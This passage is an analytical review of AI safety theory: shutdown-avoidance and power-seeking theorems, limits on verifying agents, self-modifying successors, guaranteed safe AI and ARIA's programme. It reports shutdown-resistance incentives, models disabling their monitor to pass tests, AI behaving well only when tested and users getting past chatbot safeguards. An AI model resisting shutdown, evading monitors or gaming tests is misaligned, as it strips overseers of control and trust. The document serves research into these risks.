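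Thorstad objects to Turner and colleagues' argument that avoiding shutdown is not the same as seeking control over humanity. They define power as the ability to achieve one's goals, and an agent could want that in order to save the whales. He also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others, and they say nobody yet formally understands when seeking power disempowers anyone else.

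This objection weakens the argument for catastrophe much more than it weakens the theorem as a warning to designers. If most reward functions favour resisting shutdown, designers have a problem even with an agent that does not seek power over people. Thorstad calls shutdown avoidance an important part of the larger argument, since it would explain why people could not switch off a dangerous system.

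### Dividing one state into ten

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects to how the theorem counts states. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep. The agent can move around Dreamland but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of every other branch, so most reward functions now favour going there.

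Suppose ten dream states replace A at the fork. There are now 13 end states, and the highest reward is in Dreamland in 10 out of 13 assignments, or 77%. Thorstad concludes that if defenders of the theorem accept the prediction, the danger can easily be remedied by offering every agent a Dreamland. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would regard all the dreams as much the same, they give up the kind of counting that made shutdown look unattractive.

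The second answer is better than he acknowledges. If every reward function considered gives all ten dreams the same reward, the dreams behave like one state, and the count is 18 out of 24 again. But someone then has to decide which states an agent would value alike, and the theorem doesn't provide a way to do that. The same question arises for B, C and D. If those three were just different corners of one empty room, an agent might have no reason to prefer having all three available to having only one.

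### A count is not a probability

The 18 out of 24 figure implies a 75% chance that an agent will avoid shutdown only if all 24 assignments are equally likely. If a design team gives shutdown the highest reward in nine projects out of ten, the chance that one of its optimal agents avoids shutdown is 10%, even though avoiding it is optimal under 18 of the 24 assignments.

Thorstad makes the point with an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He values helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. By the count above, 18 of the 24 ways of shuffling these numbers favour a crime. That doesn't make him likely to commit one, because he did not get his values by shuffling. An agent acts on the values it has, so shuffled values matter only if it could easily have ended up with them.

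Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some members of a family may be more likely than others in practice and that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but they reply that it may still be hard to find a reward without bad incentives. The nine versions of the ACAS X table give this reply some support, since the table's designers were experts working on a narrow task. But this is evidence about how well people write rewards, and it would be just as strong without the theorem.

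A trained agent may also pursue something other than its training reward, and Thorstad accepts that this happens. One agent learned to open chests with keys, but where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. He replies that such examples come from very simple systems and fall far short of catastrophe. He argues that language models understand people's wishes much better. When he asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, it refused to give everyone tumours for research.

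A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it does while working on a task. The models in Hudson's experiment usually disabled their monitor when their goal was to pass the tests. This shows that sensible answers about goals do not rule out interference with oversight, though it does not show that the models seek power in general.

### What random goals can predict

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the idea against Thorstad and Gallow. His agents face a finite tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of several outcomes. They maximise the expected utility of that outcome, and the model has no regions or step-by-step rewards. A "random agent" has a utility function drawn from a distribution with three properties: shuffling the outcomes leaves the distribution unchanged, every range of utilities is possible,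 and the agent almost certainly cares about something.

In this setting, a position gives an agent power through the lotteries it makes available, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the outcomes. Tarsney proves a result for each of four definitions:

| One position has more power than another if | A random agent that can choose either |
|---|---|
| it offers all the other's lotteries and at least one more | is more likely to choose it |
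| for each of the other's lotteries, it also offers every slightly different one | almost certainly chooses it |
| the first condition holds after relabelling the outcomes | is at least as likely to choose it |
| the second condition holds after relabelling the outcomes | is more likely to choose it |

The first definition roughly covers survival. A surviving agent could do nothing, which should lead to about the same lottery as being destroyed, so it has every lottery it would have had if destroyed, and normally more. The definition also covers free information, because an agent can always ignore what it has learned.

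Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, so these definitions often fail to rank them. Tarsney proves that no definition can rank every pair of positions and still predict what random agents prefer. His proof compares two kinds of influence. With four outcomes, they look like this:

| Agent's utilities | Rule out one outcome, leaving the others at 1/3 each | Raise one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each |
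|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that likes every outcome but one prefers to rule out the bad one, while an agent that likes only one outcome prefers to make it more likely. Shuffling which outcomes get which utilities never turns one kind of agent into the other, so predicting the choice requires knowing something about the agent's goals.

Tarsney concludes that the convergence claim contains some truth but may have limited predictive use. It is most informative about agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost any maximiser would find that chance attractive, unless it already expected to do very well or the attempt would mean giving up a great deal. The theorems may predict little about an agent that has many strong rivals and for which a bid for power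 is risky and closes off other options.

Tarsney adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough to worry about. That is true, but his theorems do not establish that probability for real agents, because they apply to agents with random goals. He explicitly does not claim that real agents' goals will be random or close to it.

### What a designer can do with such a theorem

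A designer can use a theorem of this kind before anyone has written a reward. Suppose a team planning a warehouse robot has only a model of its states, in which shutdown is one end state among many. The team knows from the theorem that an arbitrary reward is at least as likely to favour avoiding shutdown as accepting it. It can therefore plan for a measure such as Holtman's layer from the start, without needing a new theorem each time it revises the reward.

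The theorems also show which features of an environment create the incentive, and some of these are easier to change than a reward. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can each lead to the other with certainty in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the power of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ. If people always restarted the robot one step after stopping it, stopping it would reduce its power by at most 0.01 at γ = 0.99. Permanent shutdown could reduce its power far more.

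Once the reward exists, the team can learn more by checking the particular system than from a theorem about most rewards. If the reward is 4 for shutdown and 3, 2 and 1 for the other end states, a solver will show that the robot accepts shutdown, regardless of what most rewards would favour. Such a check can also expose faults unrelated to power, such as the repeated reversals in ACAS X, which counting end states would not have revealed. But if someone later raises the reward of 3 to 5, the robot will avoid shutdown.

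## The theorem that no program can verify every agent

Any change to an agent's code or reward can invalidate a proof about it, so developers would like one tool that takes any agent and reports whether it always obeys a given rule. Jilk argues that no such tool can exist. He calls the result unsurprising, since computer scientists have long known that no program can verify all programs. He says he wrote out a proof mainly to make its scope clear. The proof has two gaps, but extra assumptions about the rule close both.

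### Histories, good histories and Rice's theorem

In Jilk's model, an agent alternates between acting and receiving an observation. A history is the record up to some point, y₁x₁y₂x₂…yₙxₙ, where each y is an action and each x is the observation that follows it. The rule is a set G of good histories. For a cleaning robot, G might contain every history in which the robot has never emptied its bin onto the floor.

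An agent has property V if, after every good history, it chooses an action that keeps the history good whatever it observes next. To verify an agent is to decide whether it has V. Jilk puts two conditions on G:

- **Non-trivial:** some histories are good and others are not.
- **Viable:** the empty history is good, and for every good history and every next observation, there is an action that keeps the history good.

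His theorem states that for any such G, no program can decide for every agent whether it has V. To prove this, he describes one policy that has V and one that lacks it, then applies Rice's theorem.

Rice's theorem is about properties of what programs compute, not of how their code is written. If at least one program has such a property and at least one lacks it, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property. This follows from Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it eventually stops. If one could, somebody could write a program that applies the test to itself, then runs forever if the result is that it stops, and stops if the result is that it runs forever.

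Suppose a checker for V existed. For any program M, we could build a robot that runs M to the end before choosing each action, and then chooses to wait. If M stops, the robot always waits, so it has V. If M never stops, the robot never chooses an action, so it lacks V. We could therefore use the checker to decide whether M stops, and Turing proved that no program can do this for every M.

A second robot always acts, so it avoids the objection that a frozen robot does no harm. At step n, it runs M from the beginning for only n steps of computation. If M has stopped by then, the robot empties its bin onto the floor, and otherwise it waits. It therefore breaks the rule only if M eventually stops.

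### Two gaps in the proof

Jilk's definition of viability lets the good action depend on the next observation, but the agent has to act before that observation arrives. Suppose a robot must call heads or tails before each toss of a coin, and a history is good if every call so far was right. For each result there is a right call, so G is viable. But no agent can guarantee that every call will be right, so none has V. A program that always answers "no" therefore judges every agent correctly, and the theorem as stated is false for this G.

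Jilk defines the condition that would exclude this case but does not include that condition in the theorem. He calls G "consequence-independent" if the last observation never affects whether a history is good. An action that is good for one possible next observation is then good for all of them.

The other gap is that Rice's theorem requires a good policy that a computer can carry out, while Jilk shows only that a good policy exists as a mathematical function. Suppose that at step n the robot must state whether the nth program on a list of all programs ever stops. Each step has one right answer, whatever the robot observes. But no program can give all the right answers, so again no agent has V, and a verifier that always answers "no" is correct.

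This gap closes if G is decidable, meaning that a program can tell for any history whether it is good. An agent with a finite list of actions can then test each action in turn and take the first that keeps the history good. A policy that lacks V is also easy to compute. Some history is bad and the empty one is good, so at some point an action turns a good history into a bad one, and the agent only needs to take that action at that point. The corrected theorem, for agents with finitely many actions, is:

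> If G is non-trivial, viable, decidable and consequence-independent, no program can decide for every agent whether it has V.

The rule against emptying the bin meets all four conditions, so the theorem applies to at least some rules that engineers would want to check.

### What does not follow

The theorem rules out a program that is right about every agent, but it still allows proofs that particular agents have V. For example, a robot whose whole program is "wait" plainly never empties its bin. Jilk accepts this, but expects such proofs to be very laborious for general AI. Yudkowsky had pointed to microprocessors as complicated designs that engineers verify. Jilk replies that a chip's specification is usually stable before the detailed design begins, whereas developers of general AI will keep changing theirs and have to redo the proof each time.

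A checker can also reject any agent that it cannot prove obeys the rule. For example, if the rule is that a robot must never empty the bin, the checker could reject every robot whose code contains the command to do so. It would never approve a robot that breaks the rule, but it would reject some that contain the command and never use it. The theorem implies only that a checker that always answers and never approves a bad agent must reject some good ones. A developer can often rewrite a rejected agent in a form that the checker can verify.

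Another way round the theorem is to leave the agent unverified and use a shield to enforce G. Jilk's version, the "deontological governor", requires G to be decidable. He suggests writing rules as patterns that ignore most of the history, such as "anything at all, followed by emptying the bin", because a program can always check whether a history fits such a pattern. The rules must also forbid the agent from tampering with the governor.

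The theorem does not apply to finite-state agents. The two robots built around M need unlimited memory because M may need any amount. If an agent and the model of its environment have finitely many states, every long enough run repeats a state, so an exhaustive search eventually ends. Given enough time and memory, model checkers can therefore decide whether such a system satisfies any property expressed in the standard temporal logics.

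*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues from undecidability to the stronger conclusion that sufficiently powerful AI models will be unpredictable. This is partly right, because if an agent can run any program it receives, no method can predict its output for every input. But a rule may still provably hold for all inputs. For example, if a governor blocks the command to empty the bin, the robot never empties it, whatever program it is running.

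### Systems built to halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no program can verify an arbitrary AI. They propose building only systems that are certain to stop. They claim that this makes the systems' other properties decidable too, including whether a system always satisfies a given "judge function", a program that approves or rejects each output.

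Halting alone does not make agents verifiable. The second robot finishes every decision, yet no program can tell for all robots of this kind whether they ever empty the bin. Melo and colleagues recognise that loops are a problem and suggest a counter that stops the whole system after a fixed number of steps. But even a system that always stops can be undecidable if its inputs can be of any length. For example, a program could read a number n, run M for n steps, print "bad" if M has stopped and "good" if it has not, and then stop. Deciding whether it ever prints "bad" requires deciding whether M ever stops.

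Their claim does hold if the inputs also have a fixed size, as in their example of a neural network with a fixed number of layers. If the input has L bits, a checker can run the network on all 2ᴸ inputs and apply the judge function to each output. The same method works for an agent that receives b bits per step and stops after T steps, because it can receive only 2ᵇᵀ different sequences of observations.

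The number of input sequences to check grows exponentially with the number of steps. An agent with eight yes-or-no readings per step has 2⁸⁰ possible sequences after ten steps. Melo and colleagues give 2⁸⁰ as an example of a tractable number, but checking that many sequences at a billion per second would take about 38 million years. Their claim that checking any finite computer requires a much larger one is overstated for memory. If a machine has k bits of memory and no inputs, a checker can run a copy and count the steps to find out whether it ever reaches a forbidden state. After 2ᵏ steps without a violation, the machine must have repeated a state, so it will never reach the forbidden one. The counter needs only about k extra bits, but each additional bit of memory in the machine can double the running time.

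For practical use, Melo and colleagues prefer the judge function as a filter on the running system's outputs, much like Jilk's governor. They acknowledge that writing the judge function is the main difficulty.

They also propose a utility function meant to make an agent stop. It is the reward for the state the agent reaches minus a penalty for the time taken. They require the penalty to increase at every moment and eventually to exceed every possible reward, but these conditions do not guarantee halting. Suppose that after t steps the penalty is 5 − 1/t and the best available reward is 4 − 4/t. The penalty always rises and always exceeds every reward, but the score for stopping is −1 − 3/t, which goes from −4 to −2.5 to −2 and keeps increasing, so an agent that maximises it never stops. The exponential penalty they suggest for practical use avoids the problem because it grows without limit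 while the rewards stay bounded.

### Agents that build successors

An agent that writes programs may rewrite itself or build another agent, so a rule about its actions must also cover what the new agent will do. Jilk points out that this makes G undecidable, because under the rule "build only agents that have V", judging a single action means verifying an arbitrary agent. He considers requiring every successor to carry the same governor, but the successor would then need the same kinds of inputs and outputs as the original, and it is unclear whether a program could recognise every action that amounts to installing a governor.

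The agent could instead build a successor only when it has a proof that doing so is safe. Finding such a proof may be impossible, but a program can check any proof it is given. Yudkowsky explains why an agent should demand proof in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which introduces a 2013 paper he wrote with Marcello Herreshoff. Tests leave some risk of disaster at each rewrite, which a proof from true axioms does not, and the risk accumulates over many rewrites. If each rewrite had an independent 1% chance of disaster, an agent would have only a 37% chance of surviving a hundred of them.

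*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) analyses an agent of this kind. The agent has a safe fallback action, such as doing nothing, and an untrusted component that suggests alternatives. It takes a suggested action only if the suggestion comes with a proof, in a formal theory T, that the action's expected utility is at least that of the fallback.

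Suppose the suggestion is to build a successor with the same design, whose fallback is at least as good as the agent's own. The agent would like to reason as follows:

1. The successor will either take its fallback action or take one that it has proved to be at least as good.
2. Whatever the successor proves is true.
3. The successor will therefore do at least as well as its fallback, so building it is safe.

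If the successor also uses T, the agent cannot prove the second step in T. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if T proves "if φ is provable in T, then φ is true", then T already proves φ. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) concludes that a proof system can prove its own reliability about a statement only when it can already prove the statement. If the agent could prove Löb's conditional in T for every φ, it could therefore prove every statement, including false ones. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

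Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory of this strength can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if φ is provable in T, then φ is true", and add to T the assumption that φ is false. The enlarged theory proves that φ is not provable in T, which amounts to proving its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. T therefore refutes the assumption that φ is false, and so proves φ.

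Fallenstein and Soares also show informally how too much trust can go wrong. An agent wants someone to press a button and does not care when. It can press the button now or leave the decision to its next version, which will be in the same position. It reasons that the next version will either press the button or have proved that the button will get pressed later, so waiting does no harm. Every later version reasons the same way, and no version ever presses the button. An agent that uses ordinary set theory cannot complete this argument, so it presses the button.

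One partial solution is for each successor to use a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ordinary set theory, and let each later theory add the axiom that whatever the one before it proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can trust a successor that uses T₆, but after seven rewrites it reaches T₀ and has to stop. Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of theories in which an agent using any one of them can trust a successor that uses the next, so the rewrites need never end. This trust covers only statements of the form "at every time t, a condition that a program can check holds". "The AI never destroys the world" can take this form, but "somebody eventually presses the button" cannot, so the agent cannot use this kind of trust to justify putting the button off.

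Other proposals restrict the agent. Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests limiting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite, so that the new version can think but not act independently. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) weakens the logic of belief so that Löb's theorem no longer follows. Weakening the logic removes the contradiction, but an agent also needs a reason to rely on what its successor concludes.

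Stuart Armstrong observed that agents that reason with probabilities may avoid Löb's theorem. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this. It sketches a proof that an agent which chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself if its utility depends only on its outward behaviour, because for every policy that includes a self-modification, another policy behaves identically without one. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because a realistic agent cannot work out every future decision in advance. Their theorem for an agent that makes one decision at a time requires that the agent believes its own decisions are good, which they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption". Probabilities also do not remove every difficulty, since Fallenstein and Soares report that an earlier probabilistic system was subject to the button paradox in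 almost the same form.

Russell and colleagues said it was unclear whether the problem can be overcome. But it arises only when an agent must rely on proofs its successor has not yet found. The agent can still prove directly that a simple successor, such as one that always waits, is safe. It can also approve a successor whose governor tests every action against a decidable rule, because it then needs to trust the test rather than the successor's reasoning.

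## The proposal for guaranteed safe AI and the dispute over it

A gatekeeper can check each action an AI proposes without having to verify every possible AI, which no program can do. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose extending this kind of checking from narrow machines to powerful general-purpose systems. Its seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Stephen Omohundro.

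Proponents of guaranteed safe AI argue that tests alone cannot justify enough confidence in a system that could do great harm. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, and users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. An AI might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then.

### World model, specification and verifier

A guaranteed safe system, in their sense, has three parts besides the AI itself:

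- The **world model** describes how actions affect the world. For each state and action, it gives a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The set has several members where nobody knows the right probabilities.
- The **safety specification** gives each policy a number between 0 and 1 within that model, such as the probability that the policy causes an accident.
- The **verifier** computes or bounds this number. The system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range.

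The world model corresponds to φ in a verification theorem, and the specification to ψ. The AI can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the verifier checks only what it does. But the world model has to include every future effect that matters to the specification, and where it cannot be exact, it should allow for too many possible effects rather than too few.

Dalrymple and colleagues also require that an AI be able to satisfy the specification completely. "Build as many cars as possible" would not qualify, since a higher number is always better. A limit on the chance of an accident would qualify, since the AI satisfies it fully once the chance is below the limit. The AI then has no reason to optimise for the specification beyond meeting it. As with a shield, though, it can still maximise a faulty utility function among the policies that pass.

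The paper grades the possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none, only assumptions hidden in the training data | none | no quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | a trained black-box simulator | the intuitions of human judges | improvised tests |
| 2 | a learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | standardised tests |
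| 3 | causal models that experts have fully audited | handwritten rules for limited properties | randomised tests |
| 4 | models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | logic in which neural networks represent some concepts | automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | none, because the specification must hold in every possible world | parts written by AI, all audited by people | the same search, guided by the system's internal states |
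| 6 | | handwritten rules for comprehensive properties | sampling that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | everything people might want, in all contexts | sampling combined with the guided search |
| 8 | | | the same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | | | a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | | | the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

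The three scales are independent, so level 5 on one is not comparable to level 5 on another. Dalrymple and colleagues say strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. One system can also mix levels, with a stricter model of its sensors than of the people around it.

### A certificate for one street

PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* describes a project to coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the British grid using agents that learn. Grid operators have not adopted such agents because the agents lack safety guarantees. In a much smaller, imagined version that can be worked by hand, an AI charges eight cars on a street whose transformer can carry 100 kW, and tries to keep the electricity bill low.

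**Specification.** The load never exceeds 100 kW, and the cars have received 200 kWh between them by 6 a.m.

In the world model, a meter reports household demand, h, every five minutes. Residents may do anything they like, except that demand never rises by more than 6 kW in the five minutes after a reading, never exceeds 90 kW, and stays at or below 60 kW from midnight to 6 a.m.

**Verifier.** After each reading, the AI proposes a charging power, c, for the next five minutes. The verifier approves it only if c is at most 94 − h. The load is then at most

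> (h + 6) + (94 − h) = 100 kW.

This line is the certificate for the first requirement. For the second, the verifier relies on at least 34 kW being available for charging after midnight, or 204 kWh over six hours. It rejects any delay that would leave too little time. If the AI had charged nothing by 1 a.m., for instance, the model would guarantee only 170 kWh more, so the verifier would have rejected that delay.

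If grid engineers audited the limits on demand, the world model would be at level 3. The specification is also at level 3, and the verifier is at level 10.

The limits might still be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues show how to account for this. If the model fails with probability at most ε in each step, a policy proved safe in the model stays safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1 in 100,000 for each five-minute step, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is 99.7% over a day but only 35% over a year. The real street would probably be safer than this, because a jump in demand causes an overload only when the cars are using nearly all the power they are allowed.

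Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying an AI for a limited time and verifying it again before it continues. On this street, a daily check would keep each certificate at 99.7%, but the risk would still add up over the year unless new data showed that ε was lower.

They also want a monitor to watch for signs that the model is wrong, and a simple backup controller to take over if it is. The 60 kW limit is the most likely to fail. If electricity is cheap at night, residents may set their heating and dishwashers to run then. The backup could stop all charging, which would protect the transformer but leave the cars uncharged.

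The certificate also permits results that nobody wants. Because the specification does not cover wear, the cheapest approved schedule might run the transformer close to 100 kW for hours every night and wear it out years early.

### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple took the proposal to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, where he directed a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. According to ARIA (2024), he hoped to give AI the kind of safety assurances that people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation. ARIA's example of where the programme could help was the power grid, which cost £7 billion to balance in 2022/3.

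The original plan had three strands. Some teams would build tools for writing world models and checking proofs, one organisation would receive £18 million to develop AI that could use those tools, and other teams would apply the results to systems such as energy networks and clinical trials.

ARIA cancelled the second strand in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought ordinary commercial models would soon have most of the abilities the programme needed. ARIA later dropped the planned second phase, which was to cover applications to physical systems, and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme had assumed that developers might not make dangerous AI openly available, and this had turned out to be wrong.

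Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026 in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*. She writes that a timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme, which is due to end in late 2027, now aims to make society more resilient by having AI agents write software along with proofs that it is correct.

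This is a large change from the 2024 paper. A verified firewall, Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration, would protect a water system from attackers who use AI, but it would not make the attackers' AI or any other AI safe.

ARIA has funded 22 projects on the underlying theory and eight on cybersecurity, which range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* puts the cybersecurity budget at £20 million. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, the call offers £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each team that builds verified software, and £2 million to £3 million to a separate team that attacks every system in each eight-week round of work.

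There is less to report about AI that controls physical things. One team interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and is developing products with industrial partners. ARIA's account of the programme includes no measured safety result from this work.

The best practical evidence that Ammann cites comes from HACMS, an older programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA. Verified components such as the seL4 kernel withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. This is good evidence that verification can make software hard to hack, but the components were conventional programs, so it is not evidence about guarantees for a general-purpose AI.

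### Can anyone build the world models?

The most detailed criticism is *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024). Dickson accepts that verification works for software, but not that it can give strong guarantees about what happens in the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs in the onboard software would not cause a failure. Roughly half of Mars missions have failed. By one analysis, programming faults account for about 20% of the risk, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of it.

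Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also offer bounds instead of certainty, as in the calculation with ε. This is a good reply to the charge that their method ignores error, but ε has to come from measurements. Engineers could examine millions of meter readings in the street example, but they have no comparable data for a disaster that has never happened, where a small error in ε could matter enormously. Dickson is right that such a number is an estimate, even though the proof that uses it is exact.

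Dalrymple and colleagues propose that a machine for making DNA should refuse to make sequences that could harm people. Dickson argues that predicting the effect of an unknown virus would require simulating it in a human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* similarly argues that the task would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

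A reader of Dickson's essay replied that the proposal was much narrower: to prove that a machine cannot make certain known pathogens. The paper contains both versions. It lists the narrow one among the easy early applications, but its longer example requires a model of how molecular structure relates to disease. The narrow version avoids Dickson's objection because comparing a sequence with a list needs no model of the body. However, it gives no protection against a pathogen that is missing from the list.

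Dickson considers a chatbot that must not produce misinformation. The developer cannot know whether a user will post an answer online, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger, so it is unclear whose mind the world model should describe.

Dalrymple and colleagues agree that we can't expect a model of human behaviour to be both readable and highly accurate. They suggest using a conservative model, which allows for a set of possible behaviours, and requiring the specification to hold for all of them. This worked for the street, where residents could do anything within three limits on their demand. For the chatbot, the set would have to include nearly everything a person can do with a piece of text, and a verifier that allowed for all of it would reject most useful answers. The conservative approach therefore depends on having a few physical limits that hold whatever people do.

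Dalrymple and colleagues also consider requiring a chatbot never to give advice that it believes to be harmful, but they acknowledge that extracting beliefs from a black-box model is difficult. Fisher's group also defined requirements in terms of beliefs, but for rule-based agents, and a Gwendolen program stores its beliefs as entries that a model checker can read.

A specification also has to define what it forbids. Dickson points out that even a genuine photograph can mislead when someone shows it out of context, so a list of false statements would not cover misinformation. Dalrymple and colleagues instead offer a general definition, under which an action causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and a different action would have led to a better outcome.

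Suppose the charging AI leaves a car half charged, which is worth 0.6 to its owner, when it could have charged it fully, which is worth 1. The AI has caused harm if the default is 0.8, but not if it is 0.5. Somebody has to choose the default and the value of every outcome, so this definition of harm needs a utility function. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition only a starting point.

**Initial data.** Even a perfect model needs data about the present state of the world. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping one millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. The proponents concede that the laws of physics alone would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. They would infer those facts from observations and allow generously for uncertainty. How much data a verifier needs depends on the specification.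 The verifier on the street, for example, needs a meter reading every five minutes rather than detailed biological data about the residents.

The proponents' boldest reply is that good enough world models must be possible, because an AI can be a serious danger only if it can make complicated plans that reliably work, and such plans require accurate predictions. This suggests that such a model could exist, but perhaps only inside a neural network, in a form that nobody can audit. A guarantee also requires more prediction than an attack does, because it has to cover every plan the AI might choose rather than just one.

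Another reply is to change the system rather than improve the model. In the discussion under Dickson's essay, a collaborator of Tegmark's argues that engineers should design systems whose safety can be proved. This is sensible for a lock or a firewall. But a chatbot is useful because people can ask it anything and use the answer as they like, so redesigning it to permit a proof might remove most of its value. *Formal Verification is Overrated* welcomes verified software but denies that it can replace work on the safety of general AI, partly because developers who built only verified tools would be at a competitive disadvantage.

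### What cheaper proofs change

Dickson also predicted that advances in AI would not greatly help this research until it was too late. AI has since become much better at writing proofs. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten AI-generated results, each solving or making substantial progress on a long-standing open problem. Quartz (2026) reports that they came with proof files for Lean 4, a theorem prover with a small trusted kernel like Isabelle's. The files do not use "sorry", which marks a step as unproved. Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI did not reveal how many other problems its model had failed to solve.

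Machine checking saves experts a lot of work. When OpenAI presented attempts at ten other research problems that February in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), it warned that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review. When a proof is written in Lean, Lean's kernel does most of that review. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

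For guaranteed safe AI, this mainly helps the verifier. Finding a proof has always taken the most effort, and Ammann writes that this effort used to scale poorly with the size of the system. A proof can now be long and unreadable, provided a trusted program accepts it. Dalrymple and colleagues say that such a program needs only a few hundred lines of code, so they consider level 9 sufficient for formal proofs.

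The verifier also has to handle neural networks, and large ones are still difficult to analyse. One approach that Ammann's programme supports is to train a second network as a certificate. For a controller that must bring a machine to rest, the second network gives each state a number. If a checker can show that this number falls at every step until the machine stops, the machine cannot loop forever. Finding a suitable certificate is hard, but checking one is much easier, so AI can do the searching without anybody having to trust it.

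None of this improves the world model. No number of Lean proofs about the street would show whether demand can rise by 7 kW in five minutes. Dickson's prediction concerned models as well as proofs, and the ten results do not refute it, because they are mathematical and required no measurements.

### Writing and auditing specifications

As proofs become easier to produce, Ammann expects trust to concentrate "into the specs and surrounding assumptions". This makes it more important that people can find errors there. The programme is funding tools that help people put their goals into words, translate them into formal statements and look for hidden assumptions.

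Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI can also help with this by proposing specifications, criticising them, and searching for cases in which two candidates disagree. For the street, the candidates might be "the load never exceeds 100 kW" and "the average load over an hour never exceeds 100 kW". A load of 110 kW for ten minutes followed by 50 kW for the rest of the hour violates the first and satisfies the second. An engineer who knows how quickly transformers overheat can judge that case more easily than they can judge either formula.

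Tools such as *MutDafny* and the AI auditors in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* can already flag suspect specifications, and the language models that Kamath and colleagues used can draft specifications. But when the same system writes both the code and its specification, a single misunderstanding can enter both, and the proof will succeed despite the error. An independent check is therefore still necessary, such as the known answers that exposed the faulty encryption routine in *The Prover Is the Judge*.

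ARIA hopes that it will be harder for an AI to cheat when trained against a proof checker rather than tests. That holds if people have fixed a good specification in advance. If the AI can influence the specification, it can also succeed by making the requirement easier to meet.

Some disagreements about a specification come from conflicting preferences rather than errors. The owners of the eight cars may want them charged as early as possible, while their neighbours care more about avoiding a power cut. Ammann's programme also funds research on how affected people could deliberate over acceptable risks and combine conflicting preferences. Proving that a schedule meets the compromise the owners and neighbours reach would not show that the compromise is fair.

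### Safety cases

Engineers in other industries seldom rely on proof alone to show that a system is safe. They write a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to the most advanced models and says that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

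A safety case can combine different kinds of evidence. For the street, it might contain the following:

- the proof that an approved charging power cannot overload the transformer while demand stays within its limits
- several winters of meter readings, as evidence for those limits
- laboratory tests of the meter and the backup controller
- a trial on a few streets, to see whether residents use more power at night once the AI is running
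- an engineer's judgement of how much wear the transformer can take

Only the first item is a proof. The next three test its assumptions, and the last concerns a harm that the specification omits. No program can check whether the whole argument is convincing, so reviewers have to judge it, and they may disagree or miss a gap.

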